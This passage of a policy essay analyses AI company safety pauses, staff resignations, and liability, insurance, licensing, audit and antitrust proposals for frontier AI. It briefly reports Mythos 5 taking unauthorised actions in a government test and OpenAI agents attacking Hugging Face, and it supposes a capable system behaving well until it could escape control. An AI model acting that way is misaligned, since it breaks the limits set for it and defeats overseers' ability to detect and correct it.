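A company that cared only about profit might also have restricted the release of Mythos for a while. The most capable models are expensive to run, and Anthropic was short of computing power. Banks and software companies with the most to lose from hackers will pay high prices for early access, and a model too dangerous for general sale gets a lot of free publicity. A restricted release also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos's answers. If criminals had used Mythos to attack a hospital, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and perhaps a ban.

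These motives don't rule out a sincere concern for safety, but they make the case a weak test because safety and profit were mostly aligned. The restriction was also partly temporary, since by early June, about two months later, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, a public version with stronger safeguards. The case would have been a harder test if the safeguards had failed and Anthropic had kept the model off the market for a year.

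In September Nolan reported that Anthropic had paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks over the summer after two incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, after problems with its own agents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved teams to security work and let them return to their old jobs only after they had met set criteria. Both companies lost some time in a close race, but they paused after embarrassing incidents, when carrying on as normal would also have hurt them.

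**The November delay.** Anthropic then put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Skilled researchers are scarce, so reassigning them may be a greater sacrifice than the delay.

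News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay to training, while Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in general releases. The difference matters because a company that delays only a release can still use the new model internally to build its successor, while a delay to training slows that work too.

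Existing customers keep paying during a delay, so Anthropic loses only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in. If the model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost roughly $930 million at the October rate, or a little over 1% of a year's revenue. That loss is noticeable but manageable, which fits the rise in Anthropic's share price that morning.

Anthropic has therefore held back more often since it dropped its general promise to pause than it did while the promise was in force. This suggests that its leaders' judgement affects its conduct more than the written policy does. But its leaders can reverse a voluntary delay as easily as they announced it. Amodei announced a 14-day wait before new models help to build their successors, but two days later, on 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current. Amodei says he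 hopes to formalise such steps over time.

Anthropic has also done well on some goals it set for itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the system also saves it money on outside testers. The system is useful, but building it didn't require the company to give anything up.

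### Those who leave and those who stay

Employees can see things that scorecards don't cover. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving AI. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts within two days.

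Anthropic's leaders hardly disputed what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon thinks a company in this position should not be racing, whereas Amodei thinks that stopping would leave the race to others.

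David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which became public in early October, is more direct evidence about safety frameworks. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he argued in an essay for The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule, and wanted the rigour used at nuclear plants.

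OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as models became more capable. The approach works for errors a company can correct the next day, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safeguards and slows down when it needs to. The two-week training pause partly supports that reply, though it came only after OpenAI's agents had done harm.

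People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and most of their colleagues stayed. Those who stay are not neutral either, because they have shares to protect and speaking out can end a career. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes reports that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over an alleged leak, with no known connection to Robinson. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use such agreements to silence safety concerns, which makes it easier for former staff to criticise the company publicly and makes their silence slightly more reassuring.

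On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. There is a good case for this, because safety researchers make a company's models easier to sell and its promises easier to believe. A developer that lost many of them at once would find it harder to recruit and to reassure legislators. A researcher who thinks the AI race itself is wrong also has little reason to help one of the companies compete.

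The case for concerned employees staying is that the companies would otherwise carry on with less worried people in the same jobs. Only insiders can examine a model before its release or notice that a test result doesn't match the published report. At Anthropic, staff can report breaches of the safety policy anonymously, and at least 200 of them must receive its unredacted risk reports. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance received them. If the most concerned employees left, these protections would depend on people less likely to use them.

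Which argument is stronger depends on the job. Someone who trains more capable models, as Coxon did, speeds up the race by staying, and a replacement with the same skills but fewer doubts may be no more dangerous. Someone who can delay a release or expose a false report is much harder to replace. Robinson had such a job, but concluded after three and a half years that careful reports could not make up for a schedule that left too little time to act on them.

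## Which laws would change the financial incentive to be safe?

A company loses little by loosening a promise it wrote for itself. An effective law has to change what the company stands to gain or lose. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion refused a $5 billion safeguard because its own share of the benefit was only $1 billion. Such a law would lead that company to buy the safeguard even if its managers cared only about money.

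### Making the company pay for harm

Under negligence, the usual American rule, an injured person has to prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Courts consider how carefully the company acted, but rarely whether it should have acted at all. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to a road accident lawsuit, in which the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk but not whether the trip was worth the danger. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

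Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, and Weil, a law professor, wants them to apply it to frontier AI. The choice of rule matters most when no known precaution is good enough. A developer that has matched the best industry practice can launch under a negligence rule, but strict liability gives it a reason to wait until the practice improves.

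Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Weil therefore proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, his main paper on the idea, describes this as pulling the expected liability forward.

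Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life. The company can pay only $1 trillion, so no lawsuit could recover the other $9 trillion. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, the court adds a hundredth of that $9 trillion, or $90 billion, in punitive damages for each near miss. The $5 billion safeguard cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and, if near misses have the same causes, the chance of a near miss by 10 percentage points. That saves the company $9 billion in expected punitive damages, on top of the $1 billion the safeguard was already worth to it. The total of $10 billion equals the safeguard's value to society and exceeds its price, so the company buys it.

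| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages for each | Safeguard's value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $90 billion | $10 billion |
| 10 | $900 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $9 trillion, of which the company can pay $1 trillion | $2 billion |
| None | None | $1 billion |

The company refuses the safeguard in the last two rows. The larger the catastrophe, the more near misses the method needs. For the $1,000 trillion loss in the earlier example, the company could pay the right amount for each near miss only if there were about a thousand of them per catastrophe. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, society may need a regulator that approves models before release.

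I think small accidents that warn of the worst risks may well be rare. In Weil's example, an AI manipulates people into joining a drug trial, which gives its makers a chance to find out and shut it down. A more capable system might behave well until it could escape their control. A company could also train its models to avoid embarrassing small accidents while doing nothing about the large one. In a discussion below his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replies that courts should award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That is the right principle, but juries would find it hard to apply.

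The law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil found no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's actual loss would rarely be constitutional. An award of $90 billion for an accident that did $10 million of damage would be 9,000 times the loss, so it might be unconstitutional even if a statute allowed it.

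Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in Lawfare for giving lawsuits a smaller role, filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil answered in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on others. He also argued that any policy on catastrophic risk requires estimating harm that hasn't happened. That is true, but a bad estimate is harder to correct in a $90 billion verdict, which could bankrupt a company, than in a regulation that can be revised the next year.

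Weil concedes that liability can't deal with the race between labs. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, he explained that nobody could sue a lab for pushing its rivals to hurry, even if a rival's haste then caused a disaster.

Congress has started with a more manageable harm, hacking by AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for these attacks (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The sponsors argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent them (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal liability could matter more than civil liability if it reaches executives personally, because they could still face prison after the company ran out of money.

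A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Neither proposal is law.

### Can insurers do the regulating?

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. If no insurer would cover a model, the developer couldn't train or release it. This would give a say to insurers, who have no stake in winning the AI race and might take the danger more seriously than the developer's own managers do.

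But an insurer loses money only up to the limit of its policy. If the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion accident than a $10 billion one. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the kinds of AI losses seen so far, but that the same isn't true of catastrophic risks.

Nuclear power is the main precedent. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover a large reactor accident in full. Each plant now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes, up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do for the victims. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost Japan well over $100 billion.

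The shared layer has helped in one way by giving each owner a reason to watch the others, since each pays for everyone's accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings influence what plants pay for some of their insurance.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would apply this to AI. If one developer caused more damage than it could pay for, its rivals would have to cover the rest in proportion to how risky each one was. The formula might use computing power and AI revenue, much as the US deposit insurer charges banks according to their finances. Developers would then lose money from a rival's carelessness, so they might share safety methods with that rival or report it. But this formula would charge companies mainly for their size, so a large, careful company would pay more than a reckless new one.

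Five companies worth $1 trillion each could cover half of a $10 trillion catastrophe but only 0.5% of a $1,000 trillion one. Weil likewise says joint liability raises the largest payable sum less than tenfold.

Trout wants liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents to be strict, limited and exclusive. The developer would pay regardless of fault, but only up to a cap, and nobody else in the supply chain would pay. A cap makes the risk insurable. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, because a company has no financial reason to prevent losses above it. He is right about the incentive, but bankruptcy already caps what an AI developer would pay. An explicit cap with compulsory insurance would at least guarantee that the victims of a moderate disaster got paid.

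### Permission before release

A rule that blocks a dangerous model works differently, because the incentive it creates doesn't depend on what the company could pay after a disaster. Suppose a new model would add a tenth to Anthropic's October run-rate revenue of $81 billion. Each month off the market would cost the company about $675 million in sales. If a regulator refused to allow the model without the $5 billion safeguard, buying the safeguard would cost less than losing eight months of sales. That comparison is the same whatever the size of the possible catastrophe, so the company has as much incentive to prevent extinction as to prevent a power cut.

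Requiring a regulator's approval for AI models works only if the regulator can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A regulator that can't could officially approve a dangerous model or delay useful products. Delay is the safer mistake for officials, who tend to get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a cure they held up.

Senate negotiators have discussed combining a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to the Reuters report *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026). The duty resembles the one in negligence law, except that the government could enforce it before anyone gets hurt. It wouldn't settle which steps are reasonable when nobody knows how to make a much more capable model safe.

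Anthropic's draft bill applies only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A single federal decision-maker would spare developers contradictory orders, but a company would have only one department to win over, and a president who disliked a company could use that department against it.

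The timing of a test matters as much as which agency runs it. A licence required only for release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during testing.

### Who pays the auditor?

Regulators rarely have enough staff to examine everything themselves, so most proposals rely on outside auditors. An auditor who reports a serious problem can cost a developer billions of dollars, so if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a financial reason not to report it.

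Credit ratings are the standard warning about letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US commission that investigated the financial crisis.

There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment with industrial plants that had to hire pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limits, and the plants then polluted less. A pollution reading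 is much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI is hiding something, but assigning and paying AI auditors would work the same way.

American proposals haven't adopted this. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and under the FRONTIER Act they would hire their own licensed assessors. Mascellino reports that the White House accord calls for an external auditor, without specifying who should choose one, and mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

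The evidence from aviation is more mixed. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. For decades this coincided with an excellent safety record, but it failed badly with the 737 MAX, where the agency did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes. Delegation had worked partly because airliners make millions of flights a year, so most faults show up as minor incidents first. When a catastrophe would come without such warnings, safety depends more on the auditor's independence.

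### Getting the bad news out

Aviation also shows how to learn from minor incidents. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives any penalty for an unintentional violation, which makes pilots more willing to report.

This conflicts with Weil's plan. If a near miss could cost a company $90 billion, its managers would have a strong incentive to hide it. One solution is to reduce punitive damages for a company that reports promptly and raise them steeply for one that conceals the incident. The state laws on incident reporting do neither. They fine developers that fail to report, but California's maximum fine is $1 million, far less than a frank report might cost a company in lost customers.

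Whistleblowers make it riskier for developers to conceal dangers. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who trains models and happens to find a problem might not be protected. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers more widely and stop employers from making them waive that protection. The House had not voted on it by mid-September 2026.

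An employee who is protected from dismissal can still lose money by reporting a violation if the company's shares then fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission deals with this by paying people who expose financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. The same share of California's maximum AI fine would be at most $300,000, which is little to someone with millions of dollars in stock. If whistleblowers received a share, larger fines would encourage them to report violations as well as make violations more expensive.

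### A safety committee on every board

Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law so that AI start-ups must have a board committee on safety, modeled on the audit committees of public companies. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, who would recommend a compliance plan to the board and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association keep a list of willing candidates on its website.

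The committee would not change the company's profits and losses, so the $5 billion safeguard would still be worth only $1 billion to stockholders. Fan and Nguyen themselves describe the committee as serving "the benefit of the shareholders". It would help mainly when managers hide a risk from the board or don't understand it, which is a real but smaller problem.

The committee would be more useful if it could hire the auditors itself and halt a release, as the OpenAI Foundation's committee can. Someone other than venture investors should also supply the list of candidates, because those investors want their companies to grow quickly. A state that required a safety committee might lose some companies, since a corporation can move its legal home to another state without moving its offices.

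### Making everyone wait

None of these measures removes the reward for being first to develop more capable AI. To try to remove that reward, Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors.

An invented example shows how a binding wait changes the race. Two companies are each worth $1 trillion, and waiting three months costs a company $5 billion. A company that goes ahead while the other waits takes $30 billion of business from its rival. Each company that goes ahead also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy both, which is an expected loss of $10 billion for each company.

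| One company's result | If the other waits | If the other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | −$5 billion | −$45 billion |
| It goes ahead | +$20 billion | −$20 billion |

Each company is $25 billion better off going ahead, whatever the other does. So both go ahead, and each loses $20 billion instead of the $5 billion it would have lost if both had waited. A law that makes both wait therefore leaves each $15 billion better off, not counting the effects on anyone else.

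To make cheating unprofitable in this example, the law would have to set an expected penalty above $25 billion. Over 90 days, the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine of $1 million a day would total $90 million, and even the fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would total only $900 million. A company that cared only about money would pay either fine and carry on. To make a wait binding, the law would therefore need to provide for inspectors who can see what a company's models are doing, and a power to shut the work down or prosecute the people in charge.

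Foreign developers are the obvious gap in such a law. If a Chinese company is a year behind, a three-month wait takes away little of the American companies' lead and still removes the risk they would have added. If the Chinese company is only two months behind, it gets the $30 billion instead of an American company, and perhaps a military advantage too. Repeated waits could use up even a long lead.

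American law can reach foreign companies that sell in the United States, but it can do little about a model that anyone can download. Weil adds that a foreign developer could be liable for harm it caused in America, but that victims would struggle to collect damages unless it had assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments. Such treaties would help against private companies in friendly countries but hardly at all against a hostile government.

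### Could the companies simply agree to slow down?

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers, and anyone who loses money from such an agreement can sue for three times the loss. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.

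On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They claim that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal deal to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The claim looks weak to me, since endorsing an essay is very different from agreeing on a pace. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a good reason to keep future talks vague.

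Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request, for an exemption that would let the companies coordinate a slowdown. Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Altman said the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption.

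Antitrust specialists mostly agree with Altman on this. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. Although the Chamber is a business lobby, its panel was no friendlier to the AI companies than Hawley was, and one expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

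Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test methods or reports of dangerous behaviour. But an agreement on speed restricts competition directly, and a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop a private lawsuit. If a law required the wait, companies would be obeying it rather than making a deal with each other. Even the subscribers who sued don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. Antitrust law is therefore a much better argument for legislation than for an exemption.

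### The case against a central regulator

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a single federal regulator would be a mistake. AI companies might capture it, but so might doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who could lose work to AI and would lobby to make AI less useful. Ball also doubts that the government could keep up. The Commerce Department office that enforces chip export controls has bipartisan support, yet it is underfunded and uses outdated computers. Its problems are a reason to be cautious about bills that would give the same department power over frontier models.

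Ball doesn't favor lawsuits either. He thinks AI will be as basic a technology as the telephone, and phone companies don't pay for frauds that customers commit by phone. He asks whether someone who discovered a spring whose water gave apes human intelligence should have to pay for everything anyone did with the water. He also worries that one bad ruling could set the American industry back months in its competition with China.

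The phone comparison is less convincing than it looks because a phone company can't make a phone that refuses to help with fraud. AI developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests and can choose how much to spend on doing it well, so they should bear at least some of the cost when they do it poorly.

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private regulators. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and accept yearly audits. In return, it would get immunity from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The immunity would not cover harm from the developer's own use, such as a model escaping during testing. To stop developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator, the commission could revoke that regulator's licence, which would immediately end the immunity of every developer it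 had certified.

This would bring in experts whom government salaries can't attract, and competition might produce better ways of testing. But developers would want the immunity only as much as they fear being sued, and they already fear lawsuits too little when it comes to the largest catastrophes. The scheme is voluntary, so the most reckless company could stay out. A company that joined would also have less reason to prevent moderate harms, which lawsuits are best at deterring. Ball allows for a version in which immunity stops at, say, $500 million of damage, which would be a clear improvement.

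Revoking a regulator's licence may be too drastic a penalty to use. If three of the four leading developers had chosen the same regulator, the commission could punish its failure only by exposing most of the industry to lawsuits. American prosecutors faced a similar problem after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving only four large accounting firms. When they pursued KPMG in 2005, they settled without putting the firm on trial.

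Ball has since argued for stronger incentives himself. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes him as writing that companies "do not have great incentives to protect against catastrophic risks", because the damage can far exceed the company's value. The private regulators he proposes would address that problem better if companies had to join. The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way, requiring assessment by licensed private organisations.

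### Where companies could weaken each idea

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 | Easiest way for companies to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider liability | Hawley–Murphy bill and Trahan's draft | Lobby for immunity, or settle before a court sets a precedent |
| Compulsory insurance | Academic proposals | Keep the required cover low |
| Power to block a model | In the FRONTIER Act and Senate talks; informal federal review since June | Narrow the definition of danger |
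| Outside audits | Law in Illinois; voluntary under the accord | Choose a friendly auditor |
| Incident reporting | Law in three states, New York's from January | Interpret "incident" narrowly |
| Whistleblower protection | Law in California for some staff; federal bill | Limit which employees it covers |
| Board safety committee | Voluntary under the accord | Appoint agreeable directors |
| Binding wait | Amodei's outline | Write the baseline to suit the leader |
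| Antitrust exemption | Companies have asked; the administration is hostile | Widen it from safety to prices or market shares |

Courts are harder to lobby than agencies, but a legislature can override them. Congress gave gun makers broad protection from lawsuits in 2005, and AI companies could lobby for similar protection with far more money than the gun industry had. When a rule requires constant judgement, such as deciding what counts as a reasonable precaution, a company can contest it every time it builds a model. Fixed waiting periods and randomly chosen auditors leave less to argue about once the law has passed, so companies will fight hardest over the wording beforehand.
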